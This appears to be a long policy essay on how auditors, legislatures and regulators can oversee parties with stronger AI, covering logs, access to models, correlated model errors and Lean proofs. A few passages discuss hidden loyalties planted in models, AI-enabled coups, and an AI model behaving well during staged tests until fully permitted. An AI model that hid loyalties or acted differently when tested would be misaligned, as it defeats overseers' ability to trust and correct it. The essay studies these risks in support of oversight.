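An employee can stop wrongdoing without an overseer's help by refusing to go along with it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that governments may lose this safeguard as AI replaces officials, officers and soldiers, some of whom now refuse clearly unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. It cites South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

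President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to the Constitutional Court's April 2025 verdict, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, he told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The police chief ordered a blockade, and some members had to climb a wall to get in, but the Assembly still voted quickly to end martial law. The court credited citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police", so slowness may have mattered as much as open refusal. Still, some soldiers broke windows and entered the building, which shows that a human chain of command is not a complete safeguard.

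Forethought thinks that the same applies to companies. Suppose 40 employees know about a fraud and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

If AI takes over most of the work and only four people know about the fraud, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 8%. Each of the four may see more of the business than each of the 40 did, but would have to be about nine times as likely to report the fraud to keep the overall chance the same. The four may also be the people who planned it.

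Reporters would suffer most from this because they rely heavily on insiders, but auditors and inspectors would lose tips too. Hadshar sees the need for cooperation as a general limit on power, since anyone who wants to stage a coup or run a company like Amazon currently has to persuade many people to help.

### Whether AI records can replace insiders

AI may partly make up for this loss. Forethought describes AI systems as "in principle much more auditable than humans" because they reason in writing and automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. Two managers who agree on a fraud over lunch may leave no trace, but if they have to instruct an AI agent to alter 3,000 invoices, a log could record the instruction and every alteration.

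Logs help overseers only if somebody keeps them. Forethought notes that government contracts with AI companies often bar the company from retaining data, and it wants laws that make agencies log their use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records. The logs also have to be reliable, but a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted.

Even complete logs don't directly replace an insider. Theranos's former laboratory director could tell a reporter what was wrong with the company's blood tests, but an overseer with ten million log entries has to find the few that matter and understand them, and it may already lack the analytic capacity to do so. Replacing employees with logged AI systems could therefore make oversight depend more on cognitive parity, even if it leaves more evidence.

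Courts and inspectors with strong legal powers stand to gain the most from these records because they can demand them. Reporters and voters generally cannot, and an automated organisation has fewer employees who might leak the records to them.

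## Giving overseers comparable AI

An overseer with ten million log entries to search needs strong AI of its own, and providing it involves several decisions. A parliament that wants its audit office to keep up with the ministries it audits first has to decide who gets access, since the committee that acts on the auditors' reports may need AI too. It then has to decide whether to provide the best models on sale or to include models that ministries use before they go on sale. It also has to decide when access begins, how much computing to pay for, and which records the auditors may give the models.

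Finally, someone will have the power to withdraw the overseers' access to AI. If that person is the finance minister, auditors may lose access just as they begin to investigate the finance ministry.

A right to access a model for testing does not include a right to use it to examine somebody else. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model to test it, but a bank supervisor needs to use a model to examine banks.

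### Four ways to provide access

| Form of access | Main advantage | Main drawback | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | Quick, with the best public models | No access to unreleased models | The supplier, or a government that restricts the model |
| Guarantee in law | Can cover unreleased models from the first day | Slow to pass, and somebody has to enforce it | The legislature |
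| Publicly run model | Confidential data and questions stay inside | Often weaker, and needs skilled staff | Whoever sets the budget |
| Shared service | Gives small watchdogs specialists they could not hire | All its users share the same blind spots | The members or funders |

Overseers usually start by buying commercial AI. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other data from inspections of health facilities (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). Hospitals can buy the same product, so buying it can keep inspectors from falling far behind in model quality but will not put them ahead.

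A law could require any developer that supplies a model to the government to supply it to the national auditor and the legislature on the same day. This would help most when ministries have a model that is not for sale. It would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic took its best models offline to comply with a government directive.

South Korea's central bank runs its own language model on a network with no outside connection, according to a 2026 S&P Global analysis by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues. No supplier can see what the bank asks or cut off its access. But the bank has to maintain the model itself, which few inspectorates could do.

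Small watchdogs can pool their money instead. Thirty watchdogs that can each afford half a specialist could together employ fifteen specialists. The Library of Congress has proposed something similar within one legislature. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library asked for an extra $5.4 million for a central AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of both parties.

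Most overseers would probably do best with a commercial model for public documents, a publicly run one for confidential records, and a legal guarantee in case the overseen party has better AI than either.

### Forethought's case for equal access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains the most ambitious proposal for sharing access. It concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. If a head of state or one AI company's executives had such a system to themselves, they could use it to plan a seizure of power that nobody else could notice or resist.

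Forethought therefore wants developers to share capabilities with several independent bodies, and wants governments to require this through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. It would treat each capability differently:

- Strategic planning and general intellectual work should go to the public wherever possible.
- The ability to do AI research should go to a developer's employees and auditors, so that nobody can build a hidden loyalty into a model that others are unable to detect.
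- Hacking ability should go first to the people who defend critical systems.
- Military capabilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

If a developer does not release a strategic capability to the public, Forethought proposes giving trusted outsiders the same access as the head of state and the developer's executives. These outsiders could include auditors, regulators, legislators from several parties, foreign governments, journalists and academics. Those who cannot use the capability should at least be able to see logs of how others use it.

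Forethought recognises that equal access to a model can still leave power unequal, because one side may have most of the computing capacity needed to run it. An opposition party that could ask the model a hundred questions a day would have little chance of checking a government that ran a million copies of it.

The proposal depends on the people it is meant to restrain. A president who controls the best model has a strong reason to delay sharing it, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the proposed safeguards. It replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that leaders may accept limits now, while nobody knows who will be in power when those limits matter. This is a good argument for acting early, but it is weaker in a country where one leader already controls both the government and its suppliers.

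### Strengthening legislatures and courts

In a later set of proposals, Forethought focuses on the American legislature and judiciary, which it fears will fall behind the executive. The June 2026 executive order gives parts of the executive access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If Congress and the courts had to wait for general release, the executive could have new models several weeks before the bodies that are supposed to check it.

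Forethought suggests training lawmakers and judges, building tools for them, and bringing in technologists through fellowships such as TechCongress. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until Congress defunded it in 1995. In national security, it recommends that whistleblowers be free to talk to Congress and that software report suspicious AI behaviour directly to an oversight body such as a congressional committee.

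In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the law scholar Nicholas Caputo explains what such tools might do. The central problem he identifies is that agencies need expertise to govern complicated technologies, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow. When the Supreme Court was deliberating over air pollution rules in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In 2024, the court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, so judges now have to work through more of these questions themselves.

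Caputo proposes a system that lets congressional staff question the full record behind a new regulation. In an invented example, a rule costs $8 billion and prevents 1,000 deaths. The agency values each life at $9.2 million, which makes the benefit $9.2 billion. At $7 million a life, the benefit would be $7 billion, less than the rule's cost. The arithmetic is simple, but a legislator may need AI to find the assumption in a record of many thousands of pages.

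An agency could design the system to emphasise the benefits of its own rules, so Caputo would have Congress's support agencies build it. He accepts that AI cannot make legislators oversee an agency if they would rather avoid the political consequences.

### What Congress and its auditors have now

Congressional staff use chatbots to sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). In March 2026, the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, and FedScoop reported that each employee could have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. But in September, Senate offices still had no permission to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety, according to McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026).

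Rules also limit what staff may do with the tools. The House policy of September 2024 generally restricts AI to internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decisions, and requires a manager's approval for tasks such as writing to constituents, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. This caution is reasonable, but it keeps staff from using AI on some of the records that a serious investigation would need. Many staff have also fallen behind because they never had a free moment to learn, a trainer of congressional staff told AEI, an American think tank.

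The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has adopted AI cautiously. In March 2026, it listed ten uses of AI, five of them in operation. These included searching audit findings and grouping public comments by theme. A general AI tool for its staff was still a prototype.

In its *AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, GAO rated its own progress on a scale of "foundational", "developing" and "advanced". It rated four areas as developing and one, data and infrastructure, as foundational. GAO had restored the post of chief technology officer only in June.

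GAO has also been losing technical staff. More than 120 employees accepted early retirement or a payment to leave in a first round of offers, and GAO's head told lawmakers that the information technology group was "particularly hard hit", according to FedScoop. The office plans to speed up hiring in AI and data science between 2027 and 2032 (Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). It is hard to know how much faster hiring needs to be, because GAO's inspector general found that the office left some data out of its hiring times for fiscal 2024 and was inconsistent about when hiring began (Newhouse (2026), in *The watchdog gets watched*).

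The IRS, which oversees US taxpayers, is in a worse position. It had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but it lost about 40% of its IT staff that year. GAO warned that the staff cuts could limit what the agency does with AI, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

### Missing data, people and permission

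In September 2026, GAO reported on how six federal agencies had protected their data from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. GAO could not establish the full extent of the team's access or whether the team had followed security rules, because agencies withheld records. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). A better AI model would not have helped, because GAO lacked the records and a way to make the agencies produce them.

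Financial supervisors have similar trouble. In the study of 148 supervisors that Fernández and colleagues draw on, only 2% reported sustained deployment of generative AI, while 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it. Another 36% of the supervisors said it did not yet apply to their work. Data was the main bottleneck, because banks have detailed records in real time and supervisors mostly do not. Supervisors also lacked staff to develop and maintain the tools, and 56% reported limited capacity to supervise new technology.

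Bank supervisors have to justify their decisions in a way that banks often do not. A bank can use an unexplained score to decide which of its own loans to review. A supervisor that fined the bank because of the same score would have to defend the fine in court, so it may have to choose a weaker model whose reasoning it can explain, or have staff find independent evidence for what the stronger one found. Even if both had the same model, the supervisor could therefore do less with it.

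Fernández and colleagues do not think that supervisors need full technological parity. Supervisors can require a bank to have an independent party validate its models, for example, and can share tools and anonymised data with their counterparts abroad. This fits the idea of rough parity, since the supervisor only has to be able to test the bank's account. (Some of the article's authors work with a company that owns a platform for government technology, so they may have an interest in the recommendation that supervisors invest more.)

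### Losing the ability to check

Using capable AI can also make overseers worse at judging its work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill to judge a piece of work by doing that work, which AI now does for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, for example, may become worse at noticing what somebody has deliberately left out.

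The article's main evidence shows people trusting a machine too much, which is slightly different from losing skill because it can happen on the first day. In the flight simulator studies it cites, pilots missed about 55% of the problems that an automated system had failed to flag or had got wrong, although the information they needed was in front of them.

Medicine provides better evidence of actual skill loss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Spotting a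 growth on a screen is also very different from judging a loan valuation. But the fall appeared within months, much sooner than most institutions would think to look for it.

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. An inspectorate could set aside one case in ten for this. It would examine fewer cases, but its inspectors could still work if the supplier withdrew the model.

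### Two models that miss the same violations

A second model seems an easy way to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose an auditor's model misses 20% of violations and a second model also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose that the second model misses 60% of the violations that the first one missed. The share that gets past both is

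0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12%

If two AI models each miss 200 of 1,000 violations and their errors are independent, 40 violations escape both. If the second model instead misses 120 of the 200 that the first missed and 80 of the 800 that the first caught, 120 escape both. Testing each model alone would not reveal the difference, because each misses 200 in both cases.

Recent research suggests that language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the largest and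 most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, with models' mistakes becoming more alike as the models became more capable. It also reports that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

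Neither result is a direct estimate for audits. The 60% in the worked example is the chance that the second model misses what the first has missed, which is different from the 60% agreement on wrong answers. The researchers also used mostly ordinary test questions, not documents written to deceive. Deliberate deception could increase the overlap, because a company that found a way to fool one leading model would probably try it on others.

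An auditor can measure how much two models' errors overlap by giving both the same past cases and counting the violations that both miss. A slightly weaker second model may be the better choice if it fails on different cases from the first. The second check could also be a statistical test or a person who visits a warehouse, instead of a language model.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of honest filings, and their false alarms are independent, an auditor who follows up every flag will investigate 975 of 10,000 honest filings instead of 500.

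### Relying on the overseen party's AI

The Senate has approved tools from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and may regulate all three companies. A staff member could now use ChatGPT to prepare questions for OpenAI's chief executive. There is no evidence that ChatGPT softens such questions, but the staff member would have trouble noticing if it did. Depending on the contract, OpenAI might also be able to see what the Senate was asking about, and it could raise the price or end the service.

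The problem is more serious for an inspector of an AI company. Forethought warns that an audit done with the leading developer's own AI would be unreliable, because the auditing systems might have the same hidden loyalties as the system being audited. Even without hidden loyalties, a company's model is a poor choice for checking its next model if models rate similar models generously, as Goel and colleagues found.

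Overseers also depend on the overseen for skilled people. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, because few others have any.

Caputo recommends that public bodies insist on the right to audit a supplier's system and to switch suppliers, keep staff who can evaluate models, and have the state develop the most essential systems. An inspector could also use a rival company's model, although the two companies' models may make the same errors and both companies may want to avoid strict regulation. A model that the inspector can download and run gives more independence. If it is much weaker than the company's best model, it can still help confirm facts, but it will not restore parity in judging the company's reasoning.

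### Arming wrongdoers

The strongest objection to all this is that wider access to powerful AI also helps criminals, hostile states and corrupt officials. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for a supervisor can find them for a thief. Each new user is another possible leak. If 50 watchdogs each had a 1% chance a year of letting a dangerous model fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one would do so is

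1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Forethought replies that access does not have to be all or nothing. Developers can limit dangerous capabilities to vetted bodies, and several parties can monitor how those bodies use them. If the 50 watchdogs shared five secure centres, each with the same 1% risk of a leak, the chance of any leak would fall to about 5%. The centres would be more attractive targets, so they would need better security than any one watchdog had. Overseers also don't need a copy of the model, since they can send it questions over a monitored connection.

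I find no simple answer to the question of who should do the vetting and monitoring.

A government that decides which watchdogs are trustworthy can exclude the ones that trouble it most. An official licence would be a particular problem for newsrooms, because a reporter who needs the government's approval is less free to investigate it. If the developer keeps the logs, it can see what a watchdog investigating it has asked. An independent body, such as a court or a board with members from several parties, could approve users and hold the logs, but it would need its own technical staff.

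The objection is also weak for most oversight work, such as reading contracts and comparing invoices, because this work does not need a restricted model. Companies and criminals can already buy models that do these jobs well, so denying those models to auditors would protect nobody.

### Testing whether the AI helps

GAO plans to pilot its broad uses of AI, choose the criteria for judging each use when it approves the pilot, and consider ending tools that miss their targets for cost, schedule or performance. Choosing the criteria first is sensible, because an office that chooses them afterwards can usually find one that makes the tool look good. But in August, GAO had not yet developed ways to track the costs and benefits.

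Time saved is the easiest benefit to measure. Italy's securities regulator used an AI tool to cut the time needed to check a green bond disclosure for misleading claims from four hours to ten minutes, according to Fernández and colleagues. It can now check 24 disclosures in the time it used to spend on one. Even if the tool caught only half as many misleading claims per disclosure, the regulator would catch 12 times as many per hour, provided it had enough disclosures to check. But if the regulator was already checking every disclosure, the same tool would halve the number of misleading claims it caught. An overseer therefore has to measure the detection rate as well as the speed.

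A fair test would use old cases where the truth is known, assign them at random to examiners with and without the AI, and give both groups the same number of hours. Suppose each group receives 100 files with a hidden violation, and the examiners find 50 without AI and 65 with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the tool probably helps, but how much is very uncertain. With 400 files in each group, the margin would be about 7 points. Both groups should also get files without violations, because otherwise an examiner could get a perfect score by flagging every file.

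The old cases must not have been in the model's training data, or the model may have memorized their outcomes. As when measuring the access gap, a team with strong AI should first disguise the violations in some of the cases. The overseer should repeat the test every year and include examiners working without AI. If the assisted group's lead grows only because the unassisted examiners are getting worse, the tool has not improved oversight.

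## Redesigning oversight so that it needs less parity

Some overseers will never get AI as good as that of the parties they oversee, and others will get it but lack the staff to use it. Both can still change what they have to judge. The research subsidy agency in the model of deterrence shows how large a gap such changes would have to close. It examines 1,000 of 4,000 claims, and once the companies' better AI has cut the agency's detection rate to 0.15, a false claim worth 1 million carries an expected penalty of only 0.75 million.

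Any one of four changes would make cheating unprofitable again. The agency could raise its detection rate to 0.2, examine a third of the claims instead of a quarter, raise the penalty from 20 million to about 26.7 million, or persuade insiders to expose 1.3% of the false claims its examiners miss. None of these requires the agency to match the companies' analytic capacity. It can also try to limit the damage from violations it still misses.

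### Evidence that a weaker party can check

The agency can raise the detection rate by demanding evidence that its staff can verify for themselves. A company with good AI can write a persuasive report on a year of battery tests that never happened. If the agency also asks for the batteries and the name of the laboratory, its staff can test three batteries and call the laboratory.

Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Lean, a widely used language for writing such proofs, comes with a small program called the *kernel* that checks them.

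On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a way of protecting data against future quantum computers. An internal version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Few people can follow work like this, but Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, so anybody with a suitable computer can check that they are valid.

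Checking the results in Lean could not establish whether people should stop using the two standards, so Anthropic had shown them to several members of a new panel of cryptographers two weeks earlier. The panel estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using this attack against even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each component of the lattice, but the standards keep that size fixed and gain security by adding components. The panel therefore advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, and three days later NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it remained confident in them.

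Other overseers could divide the work in the same way, with computers checking the reasoning and experts using their limited time to interpret the result. Both parts are necessary. Some news coverage described the theorem as cracking advanced encryption, a mistake Richard DeMillo criticises in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

Checking a proof can take much less work than producing it. Ten days before the lattice papers, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026)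 records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Lean's users certified the proof within a day, before anyone had written it out for human readers.

A small office may still struggle to run the check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes running out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded only after Anthropic, whose work he was checking, lent him a machine with 96 cores.

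An overseer can sometimes test a claim instead of checking the argument for it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that people can generate fresh keys for HAWK's smallest version and try the attack on them. Someone who understands none of the mathematics can therefore see whether it works. Anthropic estimates that the attack cuts the work of recovering such a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, so an overseer has to rely on the argument for those.

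### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose a regulator asks the maker of a drug pump to prove that its software never delivers more than 5 mg in an hour. The company submits a proof that covers only hours starting on the hour, such as 1:00 to 2:00. The pump could deliver 5 mg at 1:55 and another 5 mg at 2:05, twice the limit within ten minutes, and the proof would still be valid. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the regulator needed.

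Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is trivially false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). An expert would notice this at once, but some formal statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. He also points out that of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

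A label can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) audited ten projects in *ProofVMM*, part of a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. Five were labelled "Proved", but two of those had established only special cases. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a theorem passes the checker because it assumes its own conclusion.

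AI can help compare a formal statement with the original, but not reliably enough to do it alone. In tests cited by Mickus and Petkevičius, 17.9% of the matches Gemini 3.8 Flash reported were false because the formal version was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake but recognised only 52.4% of the genuine matches. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no program can guarantee a faithful translation in general. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its own statement, but it gives readers no reason to trust the written argument.

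It therefore matters who writes the formal statement, and when. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that experts had written and vetted the statement of the hypothesis long before Alpöge's proof existed. Even so, Fukui describes how an early version depended on an arbitrary value that Lean assigns to a function at a point where it is undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. By contrast, Anthropic says that only AI models compared the lattice papers with their formal statements (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Three independent researchers did confirm the attack itself to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

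The pump regulator should write the statement itself, publish it, and require every manufacturer to prove it. Writing the statement well would take expertise, perhaps hired for a few months, but the regulator could then use it for every pump. The regulator would also need ordinary pump tests, since a proof about software cannot show that the motor works.

Proof checkers can have bugs too, and AI has become good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such discoveries in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write many independent checkers, 36 so far, and Breitner built one that has a formal proof of correctness. A regulator can run several of them with little extra effort. Choosing the wrong statement to prove is the greater danger, because all 36 checkers would accept a valid proof of it.

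### Examining more with the same staff

If the subsidy agency cannot raise its detection rate, it can try to examine 1,333 claims a year instead of 1,000. Without more staff, it would have to spend a quarter less time on each. A standard form could save that time by putting the laboratory, the dates and the amounts in the same place on every claim. But if faster examination lowered the detection rate from 0.15 to below about 0.11, the agency would catch fewer violations.

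The agency can select claims at random without understanding them, and companies cannot avoid selection by making a claim look harmless. The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of more frequent audits in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told officials in a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly come, whereas the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate how much the materials had cost. The share of spending that was missing fell by about eight percentage points, from a little under 30%. Officials who expected an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have moved to where auditors were less likely to object.

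Most agencies would rather examine suspicious claims than random ones. If the subsidy agency spent half of its 1,000 examinations on the most suspicious claims, it could examine only 500 of the other 3,500, or 14%. A company whose AI had learned to avoid suspicion would then face an expected penalty of about 0.43 million, instead of the 0.75 million it would face if all the examinations were random. As companies get better at predicting what looks suspicious, the agency should assign more of its examinations at random.

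Limits on the length and number of submissions protect the examination rate more directly. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Many courts limit the length of written arguments.

These limits can hurt the people they ought to protect. A company with good AI can test a hundred ten-page drafts and submit the best one, while a tenant with a complicated history may fill her ten pages with the wrong events. A company can also get around a limit per applicant by applying through several subsidiaries. Fairer rules would count a group of companies as one applicant, let officials ask anybody for more detail, and let people correct mistakes in a form before officials reject it. Forms are easier on people than page limits when the questions cover facts they already know, as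 on New York's form for answering debt claims.

Regulators can also limit the complexity of the conduct itself. International banking rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and supervisors then have to judge those models. Since the financial crisis, the rules have also included a much cruder test, in which capital must be at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their estimated risk. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England found in 2012 that a simple ratio like this had been better than the complex one at predicting which large banks would fail in the crisis. But the test counts a safe government bond as much as a risky loan, so a bank subject to no other test would have a reason to choose the loan.

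### Moving the burden of proof

In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects, but she found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more until doctors abroad discovered the harm more than a year later. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it.

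Kelsey needed less analytic capacity to find a gap in the company's evidence than she would have needed to prove the drug dangerous. Moving the burden of proof also changes what happens when an agency is overloaded. Applications wait for approval, whereas bad drugs would get through if drugs went on sale unless someone objected. But patients may die before a good drug arrives, and small companies may be unable to pay for trials.

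The burden of proof helps drug regulators because they can require companies to run randomised trials. In these trials, the company must assign patients to the drug at random and say beforehand what it will measure. Better AI cannot easily turn a failed trial into a successful one. If regulators demanded only a convincing written argument for safety, the burden of proof would protect them much less, because AI makes such arguments easy to produce.

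Cheap AI can also help a weaker party meet the burden. Fukui, a psychiatrist with no training in mathematics, sent a number theory journal what he believed was a solution to a famous problem. A reviewer declined to search the paper for a mistake and told him to write the proof in Lean first. He spent months on it, with AI coding agents doing most of the typing, and found a step he had never proved. The reviewer did not have to find the flaw, and Fukui got a definite answer that did not depend on his reputation.

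Some institutions should not shift the burden of proof to the people they oversee. A criminal court that made defendants prove their innocence would need less analytic capacity, but it would convict many innocent people who could not afford a good defence.

*Strict liability* makes a party pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In a negligence case, a court has to judge a company's engineering and management to decide whether it took reasonable precautions. Under international rules on oil spills, a tanker's owner is generally liable without proof of fault. The court mainly needs to know which ship the oil came from, and chemists can often match a sample from the beach to a ship. Large tankers must also carry insurance so that there is money to pay for the damage.

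Strict liability works less well when the cause of the harm is in dispute. If a factory's neighbours develop cancer, they still need experts to show that the factory caused it, and the factory can hire better ones. It is also useless for harm that nobody notices, such as when a company overvalues an asset that it never sells.

### Penalties and rewards for insiders

Raising the subsidy agency's penalty by a third would require no new staff, but a larger fine gives a company more reason to fight it. If companies' lawyers got the average fine reduced by a quarter, the expected penalty would be the same as before the increase.

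Higher penalties also fail against companies that cannot pay. If a company has only 8 million, a fine of 26.7 million deters it no more than one of 8 million would. To deter it at a detection rate of 0.15, the agency would have to examine at least 83% of claims:

1 / (0.15 × 8) ≈ 0.83

Other offenders cannot be fined effectively. A foreign company may have no local assets, its owners may have dissolved it, or nobody may know who ran it, as often happens with fake political accounts. Fining a government department mostly moves public money from one account to another. For companies with little money, the agency can demand a deposit or insurance in advance, or hold back part of the subsidy until the research appears. It can also ban managers personally, since they cannot escape a ban by emptying the company's bank account.

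Rewards for whistleblowers are another way to expose violations, and the evidence for them is fairly good. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, and the study could include only frauds that somebody discovered.

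A later study by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether paying whistleblowers deters fraud. Since the Madoff scandal, the SEC has offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed to similar state laws, and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

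Under the SEC's terms, an employee who exposed a false subsidy claim would receive between 2 million and 6 million of a 20 million penalty. That may make up for a lost career, which is a real risk. In 82% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could identify the whistleblower, that employee reported losing the job, leaving under pressure or having to accept different duties.

Somebody still has to understand the tips. The SEC received about 25,000 in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and AI makes it easier to send that many. An agency can protect itself by asking for details it can check, such as the location of a document, and by restricting people who repeatedly send worthless tips. Rewards for tips will also achieve less if AI replaces the employees who would have known about a fraud.

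### Limiting the damage of missed violations

The HAWK signature scheme had passed two rounds of expert review before Claude found its weakness. But the scheme was still a candidate for standardisation, as CyberScoop reports, and the flaw affected no systems in use. According to qtonicquantum, a company newsletter, HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. Because NIST grants approval in stages, the reviewers' failure to find the flaw did little harm.

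The same method can work for products. Suppose a new medical device has a hidden defect that injures 1 in 1,000 users. If a million people get it at once, about 1,000 will be injured. If only 5,000 people get it at first, about five will be injured, and there is a 99% chance of at least one injury before the wider release. Even five injuries are too many, and doctors must recognise that the device caused them, but nobody has to understand the device's design to stop selling it.

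Staged permission is much weaker against rare defects and against deception. If the defect injures 1 in 100,000 users, the first stage has only a 5% chance of revealing it. A company that wants to cheat may behave well until it has full permission, as an AI model might if it recognised the early stages as a test. Overseers should therefore keep watching after the last stage and keep the power to return to an earlier one.

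Oversight needs less parity when decisions are reversible. The cryptography panel recommends building systems so that an organisation can quickly replace one encryption scheme with another. A licence that expires after two years also makes a decision easier to reverse, because the regulator does not have to prove wrongdoing to end it. But short licences make investors nervous, and a company may become so important that no regulator dares to let its licence expire. Ending a licence also cannot undo some harms, such as the publication of people's medical records.

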